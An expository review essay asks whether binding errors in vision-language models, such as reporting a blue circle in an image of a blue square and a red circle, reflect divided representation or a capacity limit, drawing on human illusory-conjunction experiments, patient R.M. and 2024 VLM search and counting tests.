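# Binding errors in vision-language models and whether they show divided representation

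## What binding is, and what divided representation would be

In the study of vision, binding means representing which features, such as colours, shapes and positions, belong to the same object. Suppose one picture shows a red square and a blue circle, and another shows a blue square and a red circle. Both contain the same features (red, blue, square and circle), so a list of features cannot distinguish them. People easily tell the pictures apart, so the human visual system must represent more than the list. Psychologists and neuroscientists have debated for decades how it does this, a question known as the binding problem.

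The same problem has come up again with vision-language models (VLMs), neural networks that take images and text together and usually answer in text. A VLM can describe a complicated photograph well and still make mistakes about a handful of coloured shapes. Some of these mistakes are binding errors, in which the model combines features that are present in the scene but belong to different objects. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a blue circle reported in an image that contains a blue square and a red circle. People make such errors too, which psychologists call illusory conjunctions, when they have to respond very fast or when something overloads their attention. Binding errors might show that a system's representations are divided, so that no single process in it has access to the whole scene, or they might show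 only that a single process can handle few objects at a time.

Some mistakes about objects are not binding errors. If an image holds a blue square and a red circle and the model reports a green circle, it has named a color that isn't in the image. If it leaves out the circle, it has missed an object. Miscounts and failures to find a target may or may not come from bad binding. Much of the evidence on VLMs consists of counts and searches, so researchers have to infer binding errors from them.

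### Features and objects

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, state the point about lists mathematically by describing a scene in two ways. The feature code, F, has one entry for each feature, which is 1 if the feature occurs anywhere in the scene and 0 otherwise. The object code, O, does the same for each possible object, meaning each combination of features. With two colours and two shapes, F has four entries (red, blue, square, circle) and O happens to have four as well (red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle). The first picture has F = (1,1,1,1) and O = (1,0,0,1). The second has the same F, but O = (0,1,1,0).

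O determines F, but not the reverse, because seven different sets of objects give F = (1,1,1,1): the two pictures, the four scenes with three of the objects, and the scene with all four.

Huang and colleagues then define the binding information in a system's internal representation, Z, as the mutual information between O and Z:

I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z)

Here H(O) is the uncertainty about which objects are present before Z is known, and H(O|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. Suppose the two pictures are the only possible scenes and are equally likely, so that H(O) is one bit. If a system's Z contained only the feature list, H(O|Z) would also be one bit, and the system would hold no binding information even though it had every feature right. For richer sets of scenes, where knowing the features does narrow down the objects, a second measure subtracts the information Z carries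 about the features: I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z).

The definition depends on what counts as a feature and what counts as an object. "Human" can be either, depending on the analysis, and position often has to count as a feature, since otherwise two identical red squares would be one object. More importantly, the measure captures what an outside decoder could recover from Z, and Huang and colleagues point out that the model itself may not use that information. A model could therefore represent the right pairing and still report the wrong one, so a binding error in its answer does not by itself show that the binding information was missing.

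In *Sensory Binding Without Sensory Individuals*, the philosopher Quilty-Dunn separates binding, the ability to distinguish different combinations of the same features, from any particular explanation of it. The usual explanation is that the visual system picks out an object and attributes properties to it, as in the thought "that object is red and square". Quilty-Dunn accepts that human vision often works this way but argues that pictures bind features without attribution. In a photograph of a marble cylinder next to a wooden cube, the part that shows the marble also shows the cylinder's shape, and no separate symbol stands for the object. A VLM might therefore bind features correctly even if it contains nothing like a file for each object.

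### Compositional and conjunctive codes

Whether binding is difficult for a system depends on how it codes objects. A unit is any internal element whose activity stands for something, such as a neuron in a brain or a direction in a model's vectors. A compositional code has one unit for each feature, shared by all objects with that feature. A conjunctive code has a separate unit for every combination of features. For 10 colours and 10 shapes, the compositional code needs 10 + 10 = 20 units and the conjunctive code needs 10 × 10 = 100. With 10 textures as well, the numbers become 30 and 1,000. In general, for k kinds of feature with n values each, the compositional code needs kn units and the conjunctive code needs n to the power k.

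The two pictures show what the saving costs.

| Scene | Active units, compositional code | Active units, conjunctive code |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | red, blue, square, circle | red-square, blue-circle |
| Blue square, red circle | red, blue, square, circle | blue-square, red-circle |

Under the compositional code, the same units are active for both scenes, so the system can't tell the scenes apart without a further mechanism to mark which units go together. The conjunctive code doesn't need this mechanism because it uses different units for different combinations of features.

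The compositional code still has advantages for a brain or a network beyond needing fewer units. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, stress generalisation. Because the same unit for red helps represent all red things, whatever a system learns about red triangles can carry over to other red things, which a conjunctive code does not allow. They also take the binding errors of VLMs as a sign that the models have learned compositional representations, since in a conjunctive code the representations of different objects would not interfere and there would be nothing to misbind. Frankland, Webb and Cohen, in *No Coincidence, George*, go further and argue that compositional coding is why people can process only a few items at once.

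Inferring a model's code from its errors is reasonable but needs some care, because a noisy conjunctive code could also produce a wrong answer if the unit for a red circle became active instead of the unit for a red square. But such noise would introduce features absent from the scene about as often as features of a neighbouring object. An excess of recombinations, meaning wrong answers made of features that are in the image, is therefore evidence of shared units.

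Researchers can also examine the code directly by comparing a model's internal vectors for single objects. In a purely compositional code, a red square and a red circle share half their active units. In a purely conjunctive code they share none, so a red square is no closer to a red circle than to a blue circle. Haputhanthri and colleagues tested current models and found similarity between these two extremes. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, also see growing evidence that neural networks, including VLMs, learn compositional representations.

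Real systems may well sit between the extremes. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021) mentions coarse codes, in which each unit responds to a range of combinations. Interference in such a code is a matter of degree, and objects with similar features are more likely to be confused than objects with different ones. The same paper argues that the binding problem results from how a particular visual system was built, by evolution or by people, and is not intrinsic to vision. A VLM is built very differently from a brain, so experiments have to show whether it has the same problem.

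### How a vision-language model handles an image

A VLM has two large parts, a vision encoder and a language model, connected by a small network. If its representations are divided, the division has to lie somewhere among these parts.

The vision encoder turns the image into vectors, which are rows of numbers. Most current encoders follow the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced. It works in these steps:

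1. The encoder cuts the image into square patches. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives HW/P² of them.
2. It converts the pixel values of each patch into a vector by a learned linear map.
3. It adds to each vector a second one that marks where in the image the patch lies.
4. It passes all the vectors through a stack of layers in which each takes in information from the others.

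A patch token is the vector that represents one image patch. After the last layer, it holds information about more than its own patch. For example, the token for a bit of red edge can also hold information about the shape the edge belongs to.

Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches 14 pixels wide, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Its encoder produces a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 vectors, then averages neighbouring vectors down to a 16 by 16 grid, so the language model receives 256 tokens. Each token covers a block 56 pixels wide, and two small shapes inside one block have to share a token. Other models compress less. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network that merges each group of 2 by 2 vectors into one token. Many encoders also compute a single summary vector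 for the entire image, but VLMs that answer in text generally work from the full set of tokens.

The connecting network translates the patch tokens into the format of the language model, which receives them in one sequence with the tokens of the user's question. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the image tokens come before the text. The same layers then process both. The architecture does not separate one part of the image from another, or colour from shape. Training could still produce such a division in a network that allows information to pass freely, but it could not be inferred from the architecture alone.

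Information moves between tokens through attention heads. A head takes a query vector q from one token and compares it with a key vector k from every token it can draw on (in the language model, only the token itself and earlier ones). It turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1. Leaving aside a scaling constant, the weight on token i is

a_i = exp(q·k_i) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j)

The head then copies over the weighted average Σ a_i v_i, where v_i is the information that token i has to offer.

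For example, a user might ask for the colour of the circle in a picture of a red square and a blue circle. If a head puts a weight of 0.95 on the circle's token and 0.05 on the square's, it copies nearly all blue. If the weights are 0.5 and 0.5, it copies as much red as blue, and the average no longer shows which colour came with which shape. A real model has many heads and layers and can use position to keep objects apart, so one blurred average need not make the answer wrong. Still, a single connected system could answer "red" in this example, even with access to every relevant token.

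*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the standard way a model generates an answer. The model computes a probability for each possible next token given everything before it, selects one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. An immediate one-word answer comes from a single pass through the layers. If the model writes out some reasoning first, each written token gets its own pass, and each pass can draw on the patch tokens again as well as on the text so far. The model can then use serial processing, handling objects one after another as a person with time to look might do. For example, it might note a red square at the top left before it gets to a blue circle. Qwen3-VL comes in "thinking" and "non-thinking" versions. A failure in one-pass answers may not carry over to a model that reasons in writing first.

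### Object, access and phenomenal unity

"Divided" can mean several things, and most of the distinctions come from philosophy of mind. In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, Bayne and Chalmers (2003) distinguish several ways two mental states can be unified, three of which matter for binding.

Two states have object unity (also called "objectual unity") when they present features as belonging to one object. Someone looking at a red book, for example, experiences the redness and the rectangular shape as belonging to the same thing. Object unity concerns how a subject represents the world, which can differ from how the world is. A person may see a car and hear its engine, yet hear the noise as coming from behind them. Both experiences are of the same car, but they lack object unity.

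Suppose one state has the content P and another has the content Q, and each content is available for report, reasoning and the control of behaviour. The states have access unity if the conjunction, P and Q, is also available for those purposes. Two states have phenomenal unity if there is something it is like to be in both at once, over and above what it is like to be in each.

A binding error bears directly on object unity, but the wrong report is itself unified. "A blue circle" assigns two features to one object, so the system has joined features, though the wrong ones. Bayne and Chalmers also observe that object unity raises two binding problems. One is the engineering problem of how a system brings separately represented information together so that it can jointly guide report and action. The other is why anyone experiences the features together. A VLM's answers are evidence only on the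 engineering problem.

It is harder to say what a binding error implies for access unity, partly because more than one definition is in use. Bayne and Chalmers think access unity breaks down quite easily, and their main example is a 1960 experiment by the psychologist George Sperling. Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for 250 milliseconds and then sounded a tone to indicate which row to report. People got 3.3 of the 4 letters right on average, whichever row the tone picked out, which suggests that about ten of the twelve letters were available just after the flash. When asked for all twelve, they averaged 4.5. Bayne and Chalmers read this as a bottleneck in which each row is accessible but the rows together are not, so access unity fails. They allow other readings, for instance that people do have all the letters for a moment and that reporting destroys them.

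The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001, revised 2025) says that states have access unity when their contents are accessible to the same consuming systems. Sperling's subjects seem to meet this definition, since the same reasoning and speech can draw on any row. The encyclopedia's example of a failure is the split-brain patient, in whom surgery has cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. An experimenter shows the word TAXABLE so that TAX falls in the left half of the visual field and ABLE in the right. The patient says "able", because speech usually depends on the left hemisphere, which receives the right half of the field. When asked to write the word with the left hand, which the right hemisphere mostly controls, the patient typically writes "tax".

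Under Bayne and Chalmers's definition, both cases are failures of access unity, but they are very different. Sperling's subjects have one system that cannot take in everything at once. In the split-brain patient, under these conditions, the system that speaks does not receive the word TAX at all, no matter how short the word is or how long it is shown. Only the second definition separates the two cases. The question about binding errors is which kind of failure they are, so the second, stricter definition is more useful.

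### Two hypotheses about binding errors

The first hypothesis is that binding errors come from representational disunity, meaning that the system holds some contents in one part and some in another, and no single process can use them together. The contents might be divided by region of the scene, as in a split-brain patient, or by kind of feature, with colours in one part and shapes in another. In the second case, a process would put together an answer from both parts without being able to tell which colour goes with which shape.

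A split between kinds of feature fits a binding error better than a split between regions does. If a scene holds a blue square and a red circle and a model reports a blue circle, it must have taken "blue" from one object and "circle" from the other. Information from both objects has therefore reached the process that writes the answer, which is hard to reconcile with a clean split between regions.

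The second hypothesis is that the errors come from a capacity limit. One process can use all the contents, but it can represent only a few objects accurately at once. When there are more objects, or when they share many features, the representations interfere. The blurred average in the attention head is a small model of how this could happen. On Bayne and Chalmers's reading, the subjects in Sperling's experiment are a human example of a limit without a division, although they lose letters rather than pairings.

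Both hypotheses could be true, and some errors may fit neither. For example, an encoder that averages two small shapes into one token may destroy the pairing before any later process can use it. The error would then come from detail lost at the input, as with poor eyesight.

Neither hypothesis implies anything about whether a VLM is conscious. Bayne and Chalmers define the kinds of unity as relations between conscious states, but they define access by what a state makes available to other parts of the system. Researchers can investigate that in any system whose internal states carry information and influence its output. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the example of a zombie, an imaginary being that functions like a person but has no experience. The concept of access unity still applies to a zombie, and so can object unity if it is defined in terms of representations instead of experiences.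 Phenomenal unity cannot apply, because a zombie has no experiences to unify. The encyclopedia adds that the other notions lose some of their philosophical interest when they are separated from experience. That may be true, but whether a system has these kinds of unity is still a well-defined question about how it works.

So the results will not settle much about experience either. Bayne and Chalmers argue that a breakdown of access unity does not entail a breakdown of phenomenal unity. Sperling's subjects could not report the whole array, yet there was presumably something it was like for them to see it. Even if a VLM never confused a colour or a shape, that would not establish whether it is conscious. The 2017 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggested that binding may be necessary for consciousness of an individual object but does not seem to be sufficient for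 it.

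## Illusory conjunctions in people

Most research on binding errors in people goes back to *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980), which proposed that vision works in two stages. In the first, the visual system registers colours, orientations, directions of movement and other features automatically and across the whole visual field at once, with separate processes for each kind of feature. In the second, attention, which Treisman and Gelade described as the "glue" between features, goes to one location at a time and joins the features there into an object.

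Treisman and Gelade thought that the visual system also joins unattended features before the person becomes aware of them, but without reliable information about which ones belong together. The theory therefore does not imply that people see loose colours and shapes wherever they aren't attending. Expectations guide the pairing in familiar scenes, so people are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky. Where expectations don't help, the pairing may be random, and some pairings will be illusory conjunctions.

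### Search times

The two stages lead to different predictions for two kinds of visual search. In feature search, the target has a feature that no other item has, so people should find it in the first stage no matter how many distractors (the other items) surround it. In conjunction search, the target shares each of its features with some of the distractors, so people have to use attention to check the items.

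Treisman and Gelade gave six people cards with 1, 5, 15 or 30 coloured letters. The distractors were brown Ts and green Xs. In the conjunction condition the target was a green T, and in the feature condition it was any blue letter or any S. They pressed one key if they found a target and another if they didn't. The table gives the time each extra item added.

| Search | Target present | Target absent |
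|---|---|---|
| Feature | 3.1 ms per item | 25.1 ms per item |
| Conjunction | 28.7 ms per item | 67.1 ms per item |

According to the fitted lines, people took about 540 milliseconds to find a feature target among 30 items and about 1,260 to find a conjunction target. When the card held only one letter, the conjunction target took no longer to find than the others. The difficulty therefore came from the presence of several objects whose features could be confused.

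A person who checks n items one by one and stops at the target checks (n + 1)/2 of them on average when the target is present, and all n when it is absent. In conjunction search, the slope for "present" should then be half the slope for "absent", and the measured ratio was 0.43. The slope for feature search was flat only when a target was present. Treisman and Gelade suggest that people who see no target tend to scan the display before they answer "no".

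Two further experiments by Treisman and Gelade make it less likely that conjunction search is just a harder task. In one, each extra item added 20.5 milliseconds to conjunction search when the colours and shapes were easy to tell apart, and 55.1 milliseconds when they were similar. In both conditions, search time rose in a straight line with the number of items, and the slope when the target was present was roughly half the slope when it was absent. In the other experiment, people looked for a medium-sized ellipse among larger and smaller ones. This was slower than conjunction search, sometimes taking around three seconds, but the times did not rise in a straight line. So a search can be very slow without showing the pattern that suggests item-by-item checking.

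Rising search times are weaker evidence for serial processing than they seem, because a process that handles all the items at once but shares a limited capacity among them would also slow down as the display grew. The experiments do show that joining features takes longer when there are more objects.

People also take longer to count as the number of items grows. They can judge up to about four items quickly and almost without error, an ability called subitizing. The psychologists Trick and Pylyshyn estimated in 1994 that each extra item adds 40 to 100 milliseconds within this range and 250 to 350 milliseconds beyond it. Subitizing requires a person to keep objects apart but not to match colours to shapes, so a failure to count is at best indirect evidence of a failure to bind.

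### Treisman and Schmidt's experiments

Treisman and Schmidt (1982), in *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, looked for binding errors directly. If binding needs attention, people who have to attend to something else should sometimes see features in the wrong combinations.

Prinzmetal (1981), in *Principles of feature integration in visual perception*, describes one of their tasks. People briefly saw three coloured letters in a row with a black digit at each end. They had to report the digits first and then say whether a particular coloured letter, such as a red N, had been there. Some displays contained a green N, a red X and a blue S, so red and N were both present but not combined. Others contained a green N, a brown X and a blue S, with no red at all. People wrongly reported the target on 35% of trials with the first kind of display and 22% with the second. When the target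 was there, they reported it on 68% of trials.

In the second kind of display, someone who reports a red N has misperceived a colour or guessed. The same mistakes should occur with the first kind, so the obvious explanation for the extra 13 percentage points is that people swapped features between letters. People might also have detected "red" and "N" without combining them. Treisman and Schmidt addressed this with a matching task, in which people saw five coloured letters and judged whether any two had the same colour and shape. The number of swaps that could have created a match predicted the errors, independently of how many features the letters shared.

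Another of their experiments used four shapes in two rows, again with a black digit on each side. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, describe the shapes as circles or triangles, filled or hollow, large or small, each in its own colour. A marker then appeared where one of the shapes had been. People had been told to prioritise the digits, and they reported those before the features of the marked shape. Accounts of the experiment usually describe a display shown for about 200 milliseconds, then a field of random dots, with features recombined on 18% of trials. Treisman and Schmidt found that people reported features from the other shapes more often than features absent from the display. This difference disappeared in a version without digits.

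Attention was not the only thing that differed in that comparison. In the version without digits, people also knew in advance where the target would be. Navon and Ehrlich (1995) point out in *Illusory conjunctions* that the exposure time and the delay before the answer differed too.

The error rates also depend on how researchers set up the task. *Demystifying visual awareness* (2020) notes that Treisman and Schmidt varied the display time to set the difficulty. People make no errors when the task is easy enough, only guess when it is hard enough, and make plausible mistakes somewhere in between. On this view, the errors occur because people have to do too complex a task at once, and attention has no special role in joining features. A figure like 18% is therefore a poor guide to how often people misbind in everyday life.

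### Separating binding errors from guesses

The raw rate of recombinations includes guesses that happen to match another object. Researchers estimate how many by counting the answers that contain a feature absent from the display.

Suppose a display holds a green X and a pink O, and people have to name the colour of the X. They know that it is always green, pink, yellow or blue. Over 200 trials they answer as follows:

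| Answer | Number of trials | What it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 150 | Correct perception or a guess |
| Pink | 30 | Binding error or a guess |
| Yellow or blue | 20 | A guess or a misperceived colour |

Someone who guesses at random will choose yellow or blue half the time, and pink and green a quarter of the time each. The 20 answers of yellow or blue therefore imply about 40 guesses, of which about 10 were pink. That leaves 30 − 10 = 20 likely binding errors, or 10% of trials. About ten of the correct answers were probably guesses too.

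More generally, if C is the number of answers with another object's feature and F the number with an absent feature, then

estimated binding errors = C − F × (wrong options present / options absent)

In the example the fraction is 1/2. Treisman and Schmidt's letter displays each used three of five possible colours, so each letter had two wrong colours present and two absent. The fraction was therefore 1, and they could compare the two error rates directly.

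The correction assumes that people guess evenly among the options. If they notice that pink belongs to the O, they will avoid it when they guess about the X, and the estimate will be too low. Misperceptions can make it too high, for example if pink looks more like green than yellow and blue do. Researchers can reduce this second problem by changing which colours appear together.

There is also some evidence that people see the wrong combinations rather than guess them. In *The eye that binds* (2019), people freely reported the identities and colours of two letters. They tended to report the left letter first, and more accurately, yet they made more binding errors about it. If the errors were guesses, people should have made more of them about the right letter, which they knew less about.

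Prinzmetal's participants gave more direct testimony. Twelve people looked for a plus sign among circles that appeared for about 80 milliseconds on average. When one circle held a vertical line and another a horizontal line, they wrongly reported a plus on 18.5% of trials, compared with 6% when the two lines were parallel. Five of them said, without being asked, that they sometimes saw more than one plus or more than two lines, although no display contained either.

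### Uncertainty about location

Treisman and Gelade described unattended features as "free floating". Ashby, Prinzmetal and colleagues (1996), in *A Formal Theory of Feature Binding in Object Perception*, assume instead that the visual system has approximate information about where each feature is. On their account, binding errors come from uncertainty about location.

A simplified version shows how this works. Two letters are a distance d apart. The perceived position of a colour is its true position plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the visual system assigns the colour to the nearer letter. It makes a binding error if the random error carries the colour more than halfway towards the other letter, which happens with probability

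P = 1 − Φ(d / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is one degree of visual angle, colours go to the wrong letter 31% of the time when the letters are one degree apart, 16% at two degrees and 2% at four. Binding errors should therefore be common between close neighbours and rare between distant objects. Henderson and McClelland list many experiments in which errors did decrease with distance.

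The visual system seems to use the grouping of the display as well as the positions of the features. Prinzmetal arranged the circles in two lines, so that the vertical and horizontal strokes fell either in the same line or in different lines, with the same distance between them. People reported an illusory plus on 22% of trials when the strokes were in the same line and 15% when they were in different lines.

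Some binding survives even when attention is too imprecise to single out an object. Vul, Rieth and colleagues (2019), in *The structure of illusory conjunctions reveals hierarchical binding of multipart objects*, showed people a ring of 22 shapes for 100 milliseconds. Each shape had two parts in different colours, such as the centre and outer ring of a bull's-eye, and a line pointed to the shape whose colours people had to report. The target and its nearest neighbours had ten different colours between them, so the researchers could trace each wrong answer to its source. When people assigned a colour to the wrong object, they tended to assign it to the same kind of part, so they mistook a neighbour's centre colour for the target's centre colour more often than for its ring colour. There was weaker evidence that two colours from one object moved together.

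### Crowding, memory and mistaken letters

Many illusory conjunctions may be caused by crowding, which is a simpler explanation than either theory. Crowding makes objects away from the centre of gaze hard to recognise when others are close to them. A neighbour typically interferes if it is closer to the target than about half the target's distance from the centre of gaze. Henderson and McClelland argue that crowding can explain most or all of the binding errors between close neighbours, which are most of the published cases. Those errors occur even with long exposures and no second task. They resemble the loss of detail in a VLM that averages two small shapes into one token.

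Errors between distant objects are harder to explain this way and harder to produce. Several of Henderson and McClelland's first experiments found none, although they met the conditions that feature integration theory was thought to require. Henderson and McClelland produced these errors only after closely copying a design that Cohen and Ivry published in 1989. In this design, two digits and two coloured letters appear in a horizontal row for a little over a tenth of a second, with one letter on each side of the centre. One letter is the target, which is always an X or an F, and the other is always an O. People report the digits, then the target and its colour.

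People report the digits first, so they have to remember the letter while they do, and memory also causes binding errors. *Ignoring versus updating in working memory* describes "swap errors", in which people who have memorised several tilted items report the tilt of the wrong one. Henderson and McClelland varied the task to test whether memory explained all the errors. The last column below shows their averages corrected for guessing.

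| Task | O's colour reported | Absent colour reported | Estimated binding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits first, then letter | 7.9% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| Ignore the digits | 4.2% | 10.6% | −1.1% |
| Letter first, then digits | 2.6% | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Order given after the display: digits first | 9.4% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Order given after the display: letter first | 5.4% | 2.9% | 4.0% |

When people always reported the letter first, the effect went away, but they may have paid less attention to the digits because they knew the order in advance. In the last two rows they learned the order only after the display had gone, so they could not prepare differently, and the errors decreased but didn't disappear. Memory probably adds to binding errors but doesn't account for all of them. The negative figure in the second row also suggests that people who could ignore the digits often knew the O's colour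 and avoided it when they guessed.

The same experiments are hard to reconcile with feature integration theory. If attention covers the region between the digits and mixes up the features inside it, a swap should happen only when both letters are in that region. Henderson and McClelland found that errors were common when the target lay just inside a digit, but that the position of the O made almost no difference. They suggest that attending to a digit reduces processing of a target on the side nearer the centre of gaze, and that colour from elsewhere can then fill in what is missing.

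Donk (1999), in *Illusory conjunctions are an illusion*, raised a more basic objection. A person who sees a red T and a green O and reports a green T may have mistaken the O for a T and reported its colour correctly. They would then have misperceived one object's shape, without swapping features between objects. Prinzmetal, Diedrichsen and Ivry (2001), in *Illusory conjunctions are alive and well*, replied that such confusions do not account for illusory conjunctions. Donk disagreed in a reply the same year.

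Henderson and McClelland's figures allow a rough check of Donk's explanation. If people had mistaken the O for a target letter, and it looked as much like an X as an F, they would have named the wrong letter about as often as the right one. In the first experiment, people combined the O's colour with the right letter on 7.9% of trials and with the wrong letter on only 1.9%. Donk's explanation may account for some of the errors, but seems unlikely to account for most.

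Binding errors in healthy people are probably real, but they are less common than the raw figures suggest and depend a good deal on the conditions. The evidence is stronger in people whose brain damage makes these errors frequent even under easy conditions.

### Patient R.M.

Friedman-Hill, Robertson and Treisman described the best-known case in 1995. According to UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together*, their patient, R.M., had a stroke in 1991, at age 54, and another some months later. The strokes damaged both sides of his posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in spatial processing. Such damage can cause Balint's syndrome, in which people can often see only one object at a time and have trouble telling where things are.

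R.M. could recognise letters and colours, but when researchers showed him a red X and a yellow O, he might report a yellow X. He made similar errors with size and shape, and he described colours as shifting or "floating off to one side". The errors did not require a brief display or a distracting task. In one series he combined the features wrongly on 23% of trials, even when he could look for up to ten seconds.

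If R.M. had known only which two colours and which two letters were present, he would have paired them wrongly half the time. His error rate of 23% is the rate expected if he paired them at random on a little under half of the trials and correctly on the rest. He therefore still had some information about the pairing, though much less than a healthy person has after a glance.

R.M. also made errors with movement. In *Illusory Conjunctions of Color and Motion With Shape Following Bilateral Parietal Lesions*, Bernstein and Robertson showed him two letters that moved in different ways, and he often reported the shape of one with the motion of the other. Healthy people can also misjudge which colour and motion occurred at the same time. *A world unglued*, a review of patients who see one object at a time, reports that R.M. had great difficulty saying where items were on a screen or relative to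 one another. Both theories of binding predict that binding errors will accompany this difficulty, because without good information about location, attention cannot pick out the features of one object, and the visual system cannot match colours to shapes by their positions.

Cohen and Rafal (1991), in *Attention and Feature Integration*, also used a digit task when they studied a woman with parietal damage on one side of the brain. While she attended to digits in the middle of the display, she made many more binding errors on the side opposite the damage than on the same side. Without the digit task, the errors on the affected side fell sharply, so despite the damage she could still bind features there when she had attention to spare. R.M., by contrast, kept making binding errors even when he had plenty of time and no other task.

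### Both features reach the report

When R.M. reported a yellow X, he combined features from two objects. A healthy person who reports a red N after seeing a green N and a red X does the same, as does a VLM that reports a blue circle. Object unity fails in these cases, but the features are available together, unlike the two halves of TAXABLE in the split-brain patient.

R.M. provides the best case for calling binding errors a form of disunity. Feature integration theory puts colours and shapes in separate maps, and his damage seems to have weakened whatever connects them. He lacks the relation between the two contents, and looking longer doesn't supply it. On the stricter definition, though, his colours and shapes are not divided, because his answers use them together and pair them correctly more often than chance.

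Another result better supports the idea of a division. Wojciulik and Kanwisher showed R.M. one word in coloured ink and another in white, and he did poorly when asked to report the coloured one. But in a test where a colour word could conflict with the ink, his response times gave indirect evidence that his brain had linked the ink to the right word. If so, some process in his brain had the correct pairing while the process behind his reports did not. That would be a failure of access to the pairing, though he could still report the separate features.

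Patients with Balint's syndrome do not all make the same errors. *Seeing without a Scene*, a 2024 review, mentions one who could report only one feature of an object, so he could read a word but not name the colour of its ink. Another patient said that an opaque yellow plastic pitcher looked like a pitcher of lemonade. She saw the shape and the colour, but did not see the yellow as the colour of the plastic. She could reason about the two features together, and concluded that the pitcher must be transparent and full of something yellow.

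## The 2024 tests of search, counting and scene description

Campbell and colleagues gave VLMs tasks modelled on the human experiments. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4v and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. They expected the models to do worst when the objects in an image shared features, because a model that represents all the objects with the same units could mix them up. They also tried two of the tasks on text-to-image models.

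### Search

Each search image contained 4 to 50 distractors, and half of the images also contained a target. Campbell and colleagues made 1,000 images of each of the four kinds in the table.

| Search | Images | Target | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Flat | Green circle | Red circles |
| Feature | 3D | Red sphere | Green spheres |
| Conjunction | Flat | Green L | Red Ls and green Ts |
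| Conjunction | 3D | Red sphere | Green spheres and red cubes |

All four models had perfect accuracy in feature search, however many distractors there were. In conjunction search, where guessing would give 50%, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy dropped substantially as the number of objects grew. Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, found the same contrast in other models, with targets that had a unique colour or size.

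The perfect scores are evidence against one kind of division, in which the process that writes the answer has no access to some region of the image. If the models were divided in this way, they would have missed the green circles in that region.

The drop in conjunction search is harder to interpret, because the two searches differed in more than the need for binding. Treisman and Gelade had used the same mixture of distractors for both. In the 2024 feature search, the distractors were all identical and the models needed only colour to find the target. In the conjunction search with flat images, the models also had to distinguish Ls from Ts, and fifty letters are closer together than five in an image of the same size. A model with poor access to fine detail could detect that something was green but confuse the letters. Campbell and colleagues didn't include a search for a unique shape, such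 as an L among Ts of the same colour. This would have helped to distinguish poor access to detail from a failure of binding, because it requires recognising shape but not binding it to colour.

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) gives good evidence that VLMs of the time had trouble with detail. The researchers tested four models on seven simple tasks, such as counting the intersections of two lines or naming the circled letter in a word. The models averaged 58%, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 78%. They could count circles that were well apart but not circles that overlapped, and several models became nearly perfect when the researchers added more space between shapes or letters. Most of these tasks don't involve matching colours to shapes. The vision encoder may still have captured the detail. In two small open models, the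 researchers could read the answers to two of the tasks from the encoder's output with at least 99.47% accuracy.

Overall accuracy also doesn't distinguish false reports from misses. A model that combines the colour of a green T with the shape of a red L will report a green L that isn't there, while a model that overlooks objects will miss a green L that is there. Suppose one model finds the target in 40% of the images that contain it and never reports one falsely. Another finds every target but also reports one in 60% of the images without it. Both have an accuracy of (40 + 100) / 2 = 70%, but only the second model's errors look like illusory conjunctions. Binding errors can also cause misses, but so can many other things. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025), which uses similar tasks, reports that simpler models often answer "false" by default, so they do well on images without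 a target but miss targets that are there.

Campbell and colleagues liken the models to people who have to answer quickly, but they collected no human search data and relied on earlier experiments for the comparison. They measured the models' accuracy because reaction times are hard to obtain from VLMs. The prompts weaken the comparison further, because the models had to describe each shape and its colour before answering true or false, so they were not answering at a glance.

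*Human-Like Attention?* (2026) points out that people see fine detail only near the centre of gaze and have to move their eyes to examine the rest. This is another cause of people's difficulties with search, and VLMs don't obviously share it. That paper and *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) compare models directly with human search data.

### Counting

For the counting task, Campbell and colleagues made images of 1 to 20 objects, again both flat and 3D. In one condition, all the objects in an image had the same colour and shape. In another, they had the same shape but different colours, and in a third, they had the same colour but different shapes. In the fourth, every object had its own colour and its own shape.

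Accuracy was very high for up to five objects and dropped sharply with six or more. It was lowest when the objects were identical, highest when everything differed, and intermediate in the other two conditions. The text-to-image models had a similar limit when Campbell and colleagues asked them for pictures of 1 to 10 of a given food or animal. People recruited online counted the items in the generated pictures. Their counts and similar judgements on the description task were the study's only new human data.

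The drop occurs near the human subitizing limit, which Campbell and colleagues put at four to six objects. They attribute the effect of variety to interference. Identical objects use the same units, so they should be the hardest for a model to keep apart.

This explanation doesn't require any colour to end up on the wrong shape. If an image has seven red circles and a model exchanges the colours of two of them, nothing changes. If the circles have seven different colours, an exchange still leaves one circle of each colour. An exchange can create an object that isn't in the image only when both colours and shapes vary, and even then the number of objects would stay the same. The models counted best in that condition.

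A model that counts seven red circles as six has more likely merged two of them or skipped one than moved features between them. If location counts as a feature, a failure to keep the circles apart could still be called a binding problem, because the model has to represent "red circle" at seven places. But in that sense almost any failure to distinguish objects is a binding problem, and a wrong count is not evidence that features moved from one object to another.

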